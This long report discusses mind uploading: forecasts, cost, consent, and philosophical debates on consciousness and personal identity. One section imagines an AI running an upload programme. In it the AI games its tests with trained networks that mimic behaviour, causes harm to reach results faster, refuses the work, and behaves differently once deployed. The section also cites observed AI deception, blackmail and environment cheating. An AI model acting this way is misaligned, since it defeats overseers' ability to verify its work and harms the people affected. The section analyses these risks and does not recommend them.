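T is the time the project would take without AI, p is the share of that time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose an emulation programme would take 20 years and AI makes 90% of it 100 times faster. The programme would then take 20 × (0.1 + 0.009), or about 2.2 years, because AI would cut 18 years of work to about nine weeks but leave the other two years unchanged.

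Speeding up the AI's share by another factor of ten would save only two more months, while halving the time taken by the slow tenth would save a year. If AI could help with only half of the programme, the whole would still take at least ten years.

Amodei's estimate that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10 implies a tenfold gain. According to the formula, this is impossible if more than a tenth of the original time goes to work that AI can't speed up. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit a century into a single year, which would require that share to be under 1%. He argues that experiments and new hardware need a certain number of rounds, each of which takes time.

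The share p can change, and people disagree about which way. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of the limits, for instance by replacing experiments on live animals with experiments on cells in a dish. Schons doubts that the gains will multiply along a chain of dozens of steps, where each step depends on earlier ones and can fail in its own way. Much of the skill also comes from years of practice with delicate tissue, and researchers have never written it down. Both are probably right at different times. The first attempt would run into every obstacle Schons describes, and an AI that had worked on it could redesign the process for the second.

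### The forecasts

Schons gives the most specific dates. Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, provided researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, which might take three to eight years. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says that costs could easily be ten times higher and that human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. The budget looks low even by Schons's own numbers, since scaling up from the mouse gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome alone.

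Another detailed estimate from 2026 starts the clock when AI reaches human level or beyond, and assumes that proofreading is by then practically free. That leaves these jobs, each of which has to wait for the one before:

- learning how neurons respond and change, from two to four batches of cells: 3 to 12 months
- scanning a mouse, running the emulation and checking it: 2 to 4 months
- scanning a human brain and reconstructing it: 2 to 4 months

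The estimated total is 7 to 20 months. By the same estimate, about six months is possible if almost everything works the first time, but more than a year is more realistic.

Amodei said in 2024 that uploading was "almost certainly possible in principle" but that technical and social obstacles would probably delay it beyond the first 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. His January 2026 essay gives no date for uploads, but his use of "someday" suggests he did not expect them much sooner than he had in 2024.

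Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts which kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. The median probability was 50% for a machine-learning system and 15% for a brain simulation. Respondents mentioned the disappointing record of large simulation projects, such as the European Human Brain Project of 2013–2023, and the much greater funding for AI. Some also thought AI could make emulation possible sooner. The sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible, but that may not have biased the results towards either kind of system.

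| Forecast | Clock starts | Expected arrival | What arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | 2026 | late 2040s, perhaps decades later | a generic human brain |
| Step-by-step estimate from 2026 | AI of human level or above | six months at best, probably over a year | a particular person |
| Amodei | powerful AI | probably after more than 5–10 years | an upload |
| Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 | 2024 | even odds by about 2125 | a human emulation |
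| Caviola and Saad | no date | 15% chance of being the first digital mind | a brain simulation |

Much of the disagreement is about when powerful AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects forecasts of AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. Early in 2026, prediction markets and models of computing trends pointed to the 2030s, some heads of AI laboratories expected it within one to four years, and a large survey of researchers gave 2047 for a stricter standard. If such AI arrived in 2030 and emulation took two more years, Schons's date would be more than a decade too late. If it arrived in 2047, researchers might already be finishing the first emulation without help from AI of this kind.

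That does not explain why Amodei gives more than 5 to 10 years and the step-by-step estimate gives about one, since both assume very capable AI. The shorter figure assumes an all-out effort with around $10 billion available at the start, a volunteer ready for the scan and no one blocking it, so it is better read as a lower limit than as a prediction.

### Money, consent and permission

Ten billion dollars is not much compared with the hundreds of billions now going into AI, but it is harder to see who would want to spend it. Running one upload in real time might take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour. A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour, and an AI model can write a memo for a few cents. Uploads would probably get cheaper, but so would AI, so no employer would choose an upload for its work. Medical researchers might pay for an emulated brain to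 test treatments on, but a generic one would do for most purposes. Demand for uploads of particular people would have to come mainly from those people, or from others who wanted to preserve them.

Consent is a problem because the only plausible method destroys the brain. A healthy volunteer would be risking their life on a procedure that nobody had tried on a human. Someone close to death has less to lose and would be an easier case for an ethics committee, but illness may already have damaged their brain. Once a person has died, nobody can record their neurons in action or ask them what they wanted.

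Animal trials would reduce the risk but not remove it. If an emulated mouse could find its way through a maze the original had learned, that would be good evidence that some memories survive the process, but the mouse couldn't tell us whether it still felt like itself. A cautious team might then test monkeys, which would take longer and raise more objections, but the first human upload would still be an experiment.

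Regulators can move quickly when a treatment plainly works. As Amodei notes, Covid vaccines won approval in nine months. Uploading would be much harder to judge, because the errors that matter might take a long time to show. An upload whose synapses changed at slightly the wrong rate could greet its family by name on the first day, then gradually change in mood and habits over the following months, as people do on some drugs. Amodei also mentions that regulation or public fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight even though both worked, and uploading would probably provoke stronger feelings than either.

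Amodei expects that an aligned AI would respect these limits because it would not want to break laws or harm people to get results sooner. If he is right, the friendly AI that the chain of steps requires would make the later steps slower, and a forecast that assumes friendly AI shouldn't also assume that it skips the trials.

### Why the AI has to be friendly as well as capable

An AI that ran the whole uploading programme would need good goals more than one that only designed microscopes, because it would be handling people. A scan detailed enough to restart someone's mind would contain their memories, including ones they had never told anyone. Whoever controlled the file could copy the person, then run and question the copies in secret.

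Development would involve many failures, because an AI would get the settings right by running a draft emulation, finding out what was wrong with it and trying again. If emulations can be conscious, some of the drafts might be confused or in pain, and an AI that cared only about finishing might run and delete thousands of them. It might also go straight from one successful mouse emulation to a human. That would be a disaster if the scan had missed something, because scanning would have destroyed the brain. Or the AI might refuse to do the work because it preferred to use the chips for something else.

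Cheating would be the hardest failure to detect. When researchers don't know how some part of the brain works, they can put a trained network in its place and adjust it until the behaviour looks right, which is much easier than finding out what the original tissue did. An AI told to produce an upload that passes its tests could fill many gaps this way and end up with something close to the diary model from the start of this report, with pieces of a real scan inside it. The family might be delighted, and anyone who wanted to check the upload would depend on data and tools made by the same AI.

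This worry is plausible. In the January 2026 essay, Amodei lists deception, laziness, blackmail and cheating in software environments among the behaviours researchers have already seen in AI systems. He rejects the view that such problems must end in disaster, but describes training as closer to growing something than to building it.

AI already plays a large part in building AI. In January 2026, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own models. Amodei thought AI might be only a year or two away from building the next generation on its own.

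Testing offers only limited reassurance because, as Amodei points out, models can behave differently in different circumstances. A problem that arises in training might not show up in tests or small-scale use, so an AI that was trustworthy while proofreading neurons might behave differently when running a whole emulation programme.

### Should uploads come first?

Some people would prefer the opposite order, with uploads arriving before advanced AI and helping to make it safe. The economist Robin Hanson was exploring a world in which uploads come first as early as 1994. The safety argument starts from the fact that nobody knows how to write down good values for a machine, whereas many people already have reasonably good ones. An upload would bring them along. (Whether enhanced uploads would keep them is a separate matter.)

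Supporters of uploading compare switching on an AI that scientists sincerely believe is friendly with uploading a thousand engineers, physicists, psychologists and other specialists. If a few of the uploads turn out dangerous, the rest can restrain them, but if the scientists are wrong about the AI, there may be no one able to stop it. Uploads could also work on AI safety faster than people do. Because the evolved brain is so tangled, they might be slow to improve themselves, which would give everyone else more time to react.

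Critics reply that people often misuse power, and that an upload would have more of it than anyone in history while being cut off from ordinary human life. Timing is now a bigger problem, because AI is far ahead of emulation. At least one of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought emulation could come first only if countries agreed to pause AI. Schons took up brain emulation mainly hoping to reduce the risks from AI, but is less sure of that case today because AI has moved so fast.

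Some also argue that emulation research would make matters worse. Long before anyone could copy a whole person, researchers would understand parts of the brain well enough to imitate them, perhaps including the rules by which it learns so much from so little experience. AI companies could use those rules at once, without reproducing the rest of the brain, which might have made the result humane. On this view, the worst outcome would be a project that gets most of the way to an upload and then stalls, and this is likely to happen.

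Researchers could concentrate on wiring diagrams, which don't reveal how synapses change. This would be safer, but an upload would need that information to learn, so the work could not produce the uploads that were meant to help. A project might instead keep its findings secret, but it would have to do so for many years and with a large staff.

AI has borrowed very little from neuroscience in the past decade. One rough calculation suggests that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. Critics object that neuroscience has offered little so far because it is still at an early stage, and that an emulation project close to success would produce much more that AI developers could use. That is true, but emulation research is nowhere near that stage, and AI will probably reach human level by other means first.

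In late 2026, advanced AI looked set to arrive first whatever emulation researchers did, so neither the hope nor the fear had much bearing on the likely outcome. A long international pause on AI would make both relevant. Researchers might then have time to finish an upload, but any discovery about how the brain learns would provide a way around the pause.

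## Whether an upload would be conscious

Suppose an emulation of a particular person starts running. It recognises its family, remembers its childhood and says that it feels fine. Someone could accept all of this and still ask whether the upload feels anything. A creature is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be that creature.

This question comes before the question of survival. If all that remains of a person is an upload that can't be conscious, Chalmers argues, then that person arguably no longer exists. At best they exist as what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves normally and experiences nothing. (A conscious upload might still be somebody else, which is a separate problem.)

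Neuroscience can't yet tell us whether an upload would be conscious. No accepted theory explains why brain activity comes with experience, and no instrument detects experience. Chalmers thinks nobody knows how either silicon or neurons could be conscious, so he starts from the assumption that both can be. Functionalists assume this by default, and he tries to support it with his replacement argument.

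### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The fullest version of the argument is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. The argument starts from a system's functional organisation, which consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. Two systems with the same organisation, in corresponding states, are functional duplicates, whatever they are made of. The organisation has to be described in enough detail to determine everything the system would do. For a brain, Chalmers thinks a description at the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

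If a silicon duplicate of a conscious person could lack experiences, surgeons could remove a person's experiences without changing their behaviour. They would replace the neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Experience would be present at the start and, by assumption, absent at the end, so it must either vanish at a single step or fade along the way.

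If consciousness vanished at a single step as surgeons replaced a person's neurons with chips, replacing one neuron out of 86 billion could switch off a whole field of experience. Surgeons could then turn that experience on and off by swapping the neuron and its chip. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump. Surgeons could also replace the crucial neuron a few molecules at a time, and then the person's whole experience would depend on a few molecules.

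To show the problem with supposing that experience would fade, Chalmers imagines Joe, who is about halfway through the replacement and watching a basketball game. Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, and he believes it, because the processes that produce his beliefs work as they always did. But if his experience has faded, he sees only pale pink and murky brown, and when he complains of a throbbing headache, he feels only a slight twinge. Joe would then be wrong about nearly everything he experiences, even though he is conscious, rational and attentive.

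Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. Experience fades when people fall asleep, but so does their ability to function. Some patients with brain damage are blind but insist that they can see. He regards their reasoning as impaired, though, and Joe's is not. He concludes that Joe's experience most likely never faded, and that the all-silicon duplicate at the end is conscious too.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient whose neurons are gradually replaced by chips. The patient realises that they are going blind and tries to say so, but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons and the chips are doing what they would do in an ordinary brain seeing a red object. The patient could have the extra thought only if thoughts could change without any change in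 what the brain was doing.

### Would the experiences be the same?

Even if the duplicate is conscious, it might see blue where the original saw red. Chalmers has a second argument against this possibility, which he calls "dancing qualia".

The replacement can be divided into ten stages, each covering a tenth of the brain. At least one stage must change the experience noticeably, because red and blue are too different to get from one to the other in ten unnoticeable steps. Just before that stage, the person could be given the silicon version of the next tenth as a backup, with a switch to change between it and the original tissue. Flipping the switch would make the apple on their desk look blue instead of red, and flipping it back would make it look red again. But the person would notice nothing, even while staring at the apple, because their every thought and word would be the same as without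 the switch. Chalmers considers this even less believable than Joe's mistake, and concludes that functional duplicates have the same experiences.

Chalmers admits to a few gaps, one of which matters for uploads. A circuit can't take over from one part of a brain if it runs much faster than the other parts. Someone could slow the fast system down for the test, but that leaves open whether speed itself affects experience. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if it did. Still, the switch can't directly test an upload like Moravec's patient, which runs a thousand times faster than a brain.

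### A third possibility

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, looks for a way to avoid both sudden loss and fading of consciousness. He compares the brain to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point there is no definite answer to whether the statue is still a bronze, though it is never a bronze of anyone else.

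Each experience might be a pattern of activity across a whole brain. If so, as chips replace Joe's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as brain activity. Halfway through, it would be indeterminate whether Joe has his original, vivid experience, but he would never have a dimmer one. Nobody who is definitely conscious would then be mistaken about what they feel.

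This needs two assumptions. The first is that consciousness can have borderline cases. Mogensen defends it by pointing out that people evolved from single-celled organisms by small changes, so a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life would be surprising. The second is that the parts of an experience exist only as parts of the whole. Without it, surgeons could replace only the neurons for vision and leave Joe definitely conscious but with no visual experience and unaware of the loss. Mogensen says Chalmers accepts a version of the second assumption, but Chalmers's intuition is that consciousness has no borderline cases.

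Mogensen's proposal considerably weakens Chalmers's replacement argument, because someone who thinks consciousness requires a biological brain no longer has to accept either of the absurd outcomes. But the proposal gives no reason to think that consciousness does require a biological brain.

### When the copy is only approximate

The argument depends most heavily on the premise that each replacement does exactly what the original part did. For an upload, this means that a program can compute the behaviour of every relevant part of the brain and that engineers have captured it correctly. If neurons did something that no program could reproduce, Chalmers's principle might still be true, but it wouldn't apply to uploads, because it covers only functional duplicates.

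Any real emulation would contain errors. Computers round off continuous quantities, and in something as complicated as a brain, small differences can grow until the emulation and the original do different things. That alone may not matter much, because a brain's own chemistry fluctuates from moment to moment and its owner doesn't seem to gain and lose consciousness as a result. If an emulation's errors are no bigger than those fluctuations, it behaves as the original might easily have behaved, and a functionalist can reasonably treat it as close enough to a duplicate.

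The replacement argument doesn't show that experience would survive larger errors. If an emulation leaves out an important chemical and behaves differently as a result, its experience could fade and its reports could change to match, so the mismatch that makes Joe's case puzzling wouldn't arise.

Filling the gaps with trained networks doesn't solve the problem. Engineers could do this for larger and larger regions, until one network replaced the whole brain and merely produced the right responses. A functionalist who cares about internal organisation has to say that consciousness could disappear somewhere along this series, even though behaviour never changed. The functionalist therefore also needs to know how much internal detail matters, which behavioural tests can't show.

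### Storms inside computers

Searle also objected that simulating something doesn't produce it, just as a computer that models a storm doesn't get wet. He uses "simulation" for any computer model, so the objection applies to emulations too.

Chalmers agrees that a simulated storm isn't wet, but he doesn't think the same reasoning shows that a simulated brain isn't conscious. A simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends only on organisation, whereas being wet depends on more than that. The storm example doesn't settle whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing. Arguing from the other side, the neuroscientist Anil Seth writes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that emulating a brain will produce consciousness only if consciousness is itself a kind of computation, and that people who hope to upload themselves usually assume it is.

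Functionalism has awkward consequences of its own. Searle observed that water pipes could have the same organisation as a brain. Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who passes on signals. These people gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one person does all the work. This resembles Searle's "Chinese room", in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Chalmers accepts that the whole system, including the marks on paper, would have experiences, though the person doing the work would not share them. One could reasonably take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. Chalmers replies that it would seem just as unlikely for a mass of neurons to produce experience if people didn't already know that it does.

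### Integrated information

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from the fact that people who lose nearly all of their cerebellum slur their speech and walk unsteadily but don't report being any less conscious. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so having a vast number of neurons is evidently not enough for consciousness, and any theory has to explain why.

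According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how far a system's parts affect one another as a single whole. The theory measures this with Φ (phi), which is roughly the information the whole system generates beyond what its parts generate separately. A network with feedback loops can have a high Φ, but a network whose signals only run forwards has a Φ of zero, even if it produces identical outputs.

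In an ordinary computer, each transistor's next state depends on only a few others. Tononi and Koch therefore expect the physical machine to break up into many tiny systems, each with a very low Φ, whatever program it is running. They conclude that even a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing".

The theory allows for conscious machines. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) gives the example of a silicon brain whose physical parts affect one another much as neurons do. Such a brain would be conscious in the same sense as people are. An upload running the same software could then be conscious on one kind of hardware and not on another.

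This gives the theory's supporters an unusual answer to the replacement argument. Experience could in principle survive if the chips sit inside the skull and preserve the physical connections between neurons. But if the chips only relay signals to an outside computer, Φ falls as software replaces the feedback loops, and experience fades while the patient goes on talking normally. Supporters therefore have to accept that someone like Joe is possible, unless they adopt a response like Mogensen's.

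The computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, tests this answer on Tononi himself. In his thought experiment, someone secretly moves Tononi's brain into a computer, neuron by neuron. The resulting "Twin Tononi" still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. Then a scan of his head shows him that his neurons are inactive. Tononi and Koch call one's own consciousness the one certain fact, so Twin Tononi has to reject the theory rather than deny that he is conscious.

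The original Tononi would have to say that his twin is mistaken about being conscious. But both men claim to be certain for the same reasons, and Φ plays no part in producing either claim. Shanahan sees no reason for a defender of the theory to accept one man's claim to know that he is conscious and reject the other's.

Shanahan also proposes a bet. Tononi gets $10,000 if he agrees to run on the computer for a while, be tortured there, and have the memory erased before his neurons take over again. If Tononi's theory is correct, he would feel nothing on the computer, yet Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept. Refusing would show little, since even someone who was 95% sure of the theory could sensibly decide that $10,000 is poor compensation for a one in twenty chance of agony. The argument about certainty is stronger, but it weakens what people can prove by saying that they are conscious,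 without proving that the twin is conscious.

### Brains as living things

Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), disputes that a chip could exactly replace even the first neuron. Some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, so their activity is tied to staying alive. Nitric oxide, a gas that carries signals in the brain, drifts freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an infeasible number of places. If no chip can match a neuron exactly, the patient's behaviour will change as the chips accumulate, which removes the reason to insist that experience must stay the same.

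Seth also argues that digital computation leaves out time. In an algorithm, only the order of steps matters, so a million years could pass between two steps without changing the computation, but a living brain can't pause like that.

Seth argues that a brain's main function is to keep a body alive, which it does partly by predicting things like heart rate and blood oxygen. He thinks emotions and the basic feeling of being alive come from these predictions, and that the work of staying alive extends down into the chemistry of every cell. Consciousness might therefore depend on life. He acknowledges that he has no conclusive argument for this and that it is a minority view.

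A functionalist can reply that an emulated neuron doesn't need to clear waste. The program can track how much waste the real cell would contain and make the model fire when the amount gets high enough. It can do the same for the concentration of nitric oxide. This may take an enormous amount of computing power, but that is an engineering problem. Seth would call the result a mere simulation of metabolism, which is true, but that matters only if consciousness requires actual metabolism.

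Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If the important ones are electric fields or precise timing, engineers might build them into hardware that isn't alive. Chalmers and Seth could also both be right, since it may be that every perfect duplicate of a brain would be conscious but no digital computer could be.

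Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, take a more radical view, which they call biological idealism. They hold that experience is fundamental and that matter is how it appears from outside. They compare a conscious individual to a whirlpool in an ocean, a pattern that keeps itself distinct from the water around it, and say that this self-maintenance looks like metabolism from outside. A computer doesn't produce and maintain itself in this way, so on their view it isn't a subject of experience, and mind uploading is "incoherent".

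Unlike Seth, Bekkers and Ciaunica can grant that a chip matches a neuron's function perfectly. They think the person would still fade, perhaps feeling more and more detached from their own thoughts, until only "a speaking automaton" remained. As a partial analogy, they mention people with artificial limbs, one of whom described the device as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". A functionalist can easily reply that an artificial limb functions differently from a real one, because it doesn't send the same signals, and that the people who wear it can tell.

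They say that a patient with an all-silicon brain whose behaviour and reports hadn't changed would count against their theory. But the theory itself predicts unchanged behaviour, which includes reports. If the chips are exact, the patient will report that all is well whether or not any experience has faded. The proposed test would therefore count against the theory even if the theory were true. That leaves their case resting mainly on its metaphysics, which a functionalist doesn't share.

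### Asking the upload, or the patient

An upload's claim to be conscious wouldn't settle the matter either, because a good emulation reproduces the processes that made the original person say the same thing. Functionalists would expect the claim to be true, but supporters of integrated information theory would expect the same claim from a machine that experienced almost nothing. A complaint that colours had gone dull would be more informative, because engineers would know that they had copied something badly.

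People may decide that uploads are conscious without waiting for better evidence. Chalmers predicts that once friends and relatives have had part of their brains replaced and are behaving normally, few people will seriously doubt that they are conscious. He is probably right, but a zombie, which would behave the same way without being conscious, would be just as convincing.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a "chip test", in which surgeons use a chip to replace a part of a volunteer's brain that supports conscious experience, and the volunteer reports any change. If they say that part of their vision has disappeared, this kind of chip may not be able to support consciousness. If they notice nothing missing, that is some evidence that it can. The test relies on the report of a human being whose brain is still mostly biological, which avoids the doubts about a machine's testimony.

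A perfect chip sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue it replaced, so the volunteer will give a good report whether or not the chip contributes any experience. Chalmers foresaw this in 1995, when he wrote that there was no point in installing his switch because everyone knows what the person would say. He still thought the report would be hard to dispute seriously. But someone who distrusts a complete upload's testimony can distrust the volunteer's on the same grounds, unless testimony from a partly replaced brain is somehow more reliable. Supporters of the test have to assume, as the fading argument did, that people notice when their experience changes, even if the change comes from new parts in their own brain. Seth denies that people always notice changes in their experience.

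A report of blindness would be ambiguous too, because the chip may be faulty. Something in the brain must have caused the volunteer to say "I can't see", so the chip has probably failed to reproduce some signal or other influence on the surrounding tissue. Engineers could look for the fault and try again. Repeated failures would suggest that neurons are very hard to copy, but they wouldn't show that a perfect copy would be unconscious.

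The chip test would therefore be a useful check on the engineering, because a living brain might detect errors that laboratory instruments had missed. It would be less useful to someone deciding whether to upload to a data centre. If integrated information theory is right, a chip wired into a living brain could support experience while the same calculations on an ordinary computer supported almost none.

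## Whether an upload would be the same person

Even a conscious upload may not be the same person as the patient. If the technicians destroy the patient's brain during the procedure, they may have killed one person and created another with the same memories. The upload might believe they saved its life, but its belief can't settle the question, because it would remember being the patient either way.

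Chalmers uses "optimists" for people who think the patient survives uploading and "pessimists" for those who think the patient dies. Choosing between these positions requires a view about what makes anyone the same person from one year to the next, a question philosophers were debating long before computers existed.

### Bodies, brains and memories

Eric Olson and other defenders of the biological view hold that a person is a human animal and exists for as long as that animal stays alive. Destructive uploading kills the animal, so the patient dies however accurate the upload is. Weber (2025), in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, points out that replacing someone's neurons need not kill the rest of their body, so on the standard biological view the patient could survive gradual uploading. The patient would then be a living body with an artificial brain, and would stay behind if the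 program running in that brain were moved to a data centre.

A more popular view is that a person survives only if their mental life continues in the same brain. If surgeons could keep your brain working normally after removing the rest of your body, it is hard to deny that you would still exist. On this view, destructive uploading is fatal, but gradual uploading is survivable if a brain that slowly fills with chips still counts as the same brain.

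Derek Parfit and Sydney Shoemaker emphasize psychology. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of these links. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being ten, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being ten. In the widest version of the theory, it doesn't matter what causes the links, so an accurate, conscious upload is the same person as the patient.

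Shoemaker imagined a society that lives with dangerous radiation. Its members stay healthy by regularly transferring their brain states into fresh bodies, and he thought they could be right to regard this as ordinary medical care. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, supposes that alien machines have secretly been replacing each sleeping person's body with an exact duplicate every night, and that scientists have only just found out. If people can't outlast their bodies, you are less than a day old, and somebody else did everything you remember doing before last night. Walker expects that most people would carry on as before. They probably would, but they would have good practical reasons to do so even if they had been dying every night, so their reaction is weak evidence that people survive the replacement.

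### When the original is still alive

The psychological view gets into trouble if the scan leaves the brain intact. Chalmers imagines that technicians upload a man called Dave without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave goes home to Dave's house and friends, and it is natural to say that he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. This gives Chalmers an argument for pessimism:

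1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. Therefore, in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, replying to Chalmers in 2014, thought this largely settled the question. If the two procedures differ only in that one destroys the original, he asked, "how on earth can we avoid the conclusion" that the patient has committed suicide? A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies objects that Pigliucci ignores gradual uploading, the form Chalmers thinks people could survive. That objection is fair, but it doesn't answer his argument about scanning and copying.

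An optimist could reject the first premise and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim, and they can't both be Dave. Two things that are identical to a third are identical to each other, so BioDave would have to be DigiDave. He isn't, because he can catch a cold while DigiDave is fine, and either of them could die without the other. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre compares uploading to natural twinning, in which about 1 in 200 early embryos splits in two within days of conception. The twins are two different individuals, so they can't both be the original embryo, and neither has a better claim to be it than the other.

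Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory offers a way to reject the second premise. Roughly, a person continues as whoever is most closely related to them afterwards, provided someone is close enough. BioDave is the closest continuer while he exists; otherwise DigiDave is. But Dave's survival then depends on events that seem to have nothing to do with him. If DigiDave wakes up in Toronto, whether he is Dave depends on whether a technician in London has destroyed the original brain, even though everything in Toronto is the same either way.

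Delays make this problem worse. Chalmers describes a case in which people make a series of uploads from a preserved brain and eventually revive the brain itself. The closest-continuer theory seems to imply that an upload could be the original person for thirty years, then stop being that person when the brain wakes up. Walker notes that the theory also gives no basis for choosing among a thousand identical uploads if technicians destroy the brain and start them all at the same moment.

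Michael Cerullo argued in 2015 that a person can branch into several successors, all with an equal claim to continue the original. Wiley and Koene recommend this view in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2016). It doesn't force anyone to choose between BioDave and DigiDave, the biological and digital successors of Dave. Its drawback is that continuation no longer follows the logic of identity, since BioDave and DigiDave both continue Dave but are not identical to each other.

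Walker thinks people confuse two kinds of sameness: being the same type and being the same token (a particular physical thing). Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play survives because every printed copy is a token of the same type. In Walker's view, destructive uploading likewise destroys the token, a person's particular body, but preserves the type. If the original Dave is still alive, he has a better claim to be Dave than his upload, DigiDave, because he is both the same type and the same token, whereas DigiDave is only the same type.

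Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, objects that a mind needs a self just as a book needs a reader. Suppose two people are reading the same novel at the same pace, so absorbed that neither has any other thought. The contents of their minds match, but there are still two readers. Likewise, copying everything in my mind might give someone else a mind exactly like mine.

Even someone who doubts that there is a self over and above the mind can see a problem for Walker. If an operator planned to delete an upload because an identical one was running elsewhere, the survival of the type might console the upload's friends, but the upload itself would still have good reason to be afraid.

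| Theory | Destructive scan | Gradual replacement | Original left alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological (Olson) | patient dies | patient may survive, as the body | patient is the original |
| Same brain | patient dies | patient survives if it is still the same brain | patient is the original |
| Psychological, any cause (Parfit's wide version) | patient survives | patient survives | neither is strictly the patient if their claims are equal |
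| Closest continuer (Nozick) | patient survives | patient survives | patient is the original |
| Branching (Cerullo) | patient survives | patient survives | both continue the patient |
| Type and token (Walker) | type survives, token dies | type survives; token survives if the body counts as the same | original keeps both; upload has only the type |

### One per cent a month

Chalmers also has an argument for optimism. He imagines surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. They replace another 1% each month, and after 100 months none of the biological brain is left.

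1. Each month, the person after the operation is the same person as before it.
2. If that is true of every month, the person after 100 months is Dave.
3. Therefore, the person after 100 months is Dave.

The second premise relies on the same rule that caused the problem for DigiDave, that things identical to the same thing are identical to each other. A pessimist therefore has to reject the first premise and say that one of the operations kills Dave. But that operation could be split into smaller and smaller ones, as in the argument about consciousness, until a single neuron made the difference between life and death. People lose neurons all the time, so if losing one could be fatal, anyone might have died several times without noticing.

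A pessimist could say instead that Dave dies gradually. Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain also changes gradually over the years, so the same might be true of all of us.

Hauskeller thinks arguments of this kind are always fallacious. Water at 20 degrees stays liquid if you cool it by one degree, and so does water at 19, but it doesn't follow that water never freezes. The self might likewise survive many replacements and then vanish at some critical point. Hauskeller is right that harmless-looking steps can lead to a sudden change. But freezing is easy to see, whereas Dave's self would have to disappear without any effect on what he thought, said or did.

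Hauskeller's objection works better against the version he had in mind, Ray Kurzweil's story about a man called Jack. Jack starts with cochlear implants and adds other devices, but then, unlike Dave, he has his whole brain scanned and replaced all at once. That last step makes a copy, and Hauskeller argues that only information can be copied and that the self is not information.

*Downloading Hauskeller*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, gives another example. Someone overlays a picture of the blogger, one line of pixels at a time, with a picture of his identical twin. Nobody can see any change, but the result is a picture of the twin. So a gradual, invisible process can replace one thing with another. But the new pixels come from the twin, whereas the surgeons model each of Dave's chips on his own neurons, which is closer to restoring a faded photograph from a scan of itself.

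### Can speed matter?

If Dave can survive 100 months of operations, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive the same operations over a few hours. Chalmers then shortens the procedure to minutes and to seconds, until the surgeons replace the whole brain at once. If no increase in speed kills Dave, he also survives instant destructive uploading. That conclusion contradicts the argument from nondestructive uploading, so at least one of the two arguments must be wrong.

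Wiley and Koene use this sequence to argue that either gradual replacement and destructive scanning both preserve the person or neither does. They assume that both methods work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom. Even gradual replacement would have to be fast. Finishing in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and finishing in one day would mean replacing a million every second. If slow replacement preserves the person and instant replacement doesn't, then either there is an exact speed above which the patient dies, or some range of speeds produces someone who is partly the patient and partly someone new. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd because the finished brain is the same in every case.

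They then make the same argument about distance. An upload might wake up across the room from the old brain, or on another planet, but replacing neurons in place also involves movement, because an artificial neuron can't occupy exactly the same space as the original. Its centre is perhaps 10 to 100 microns away. Over 86 billion neurons, these shifts add up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres. The total is a little misleading, because each neuron's function moves only a tiny distance. Still, anyone who thinks that distance matters has to explain why the person would survive a move of microns but not one of metres.

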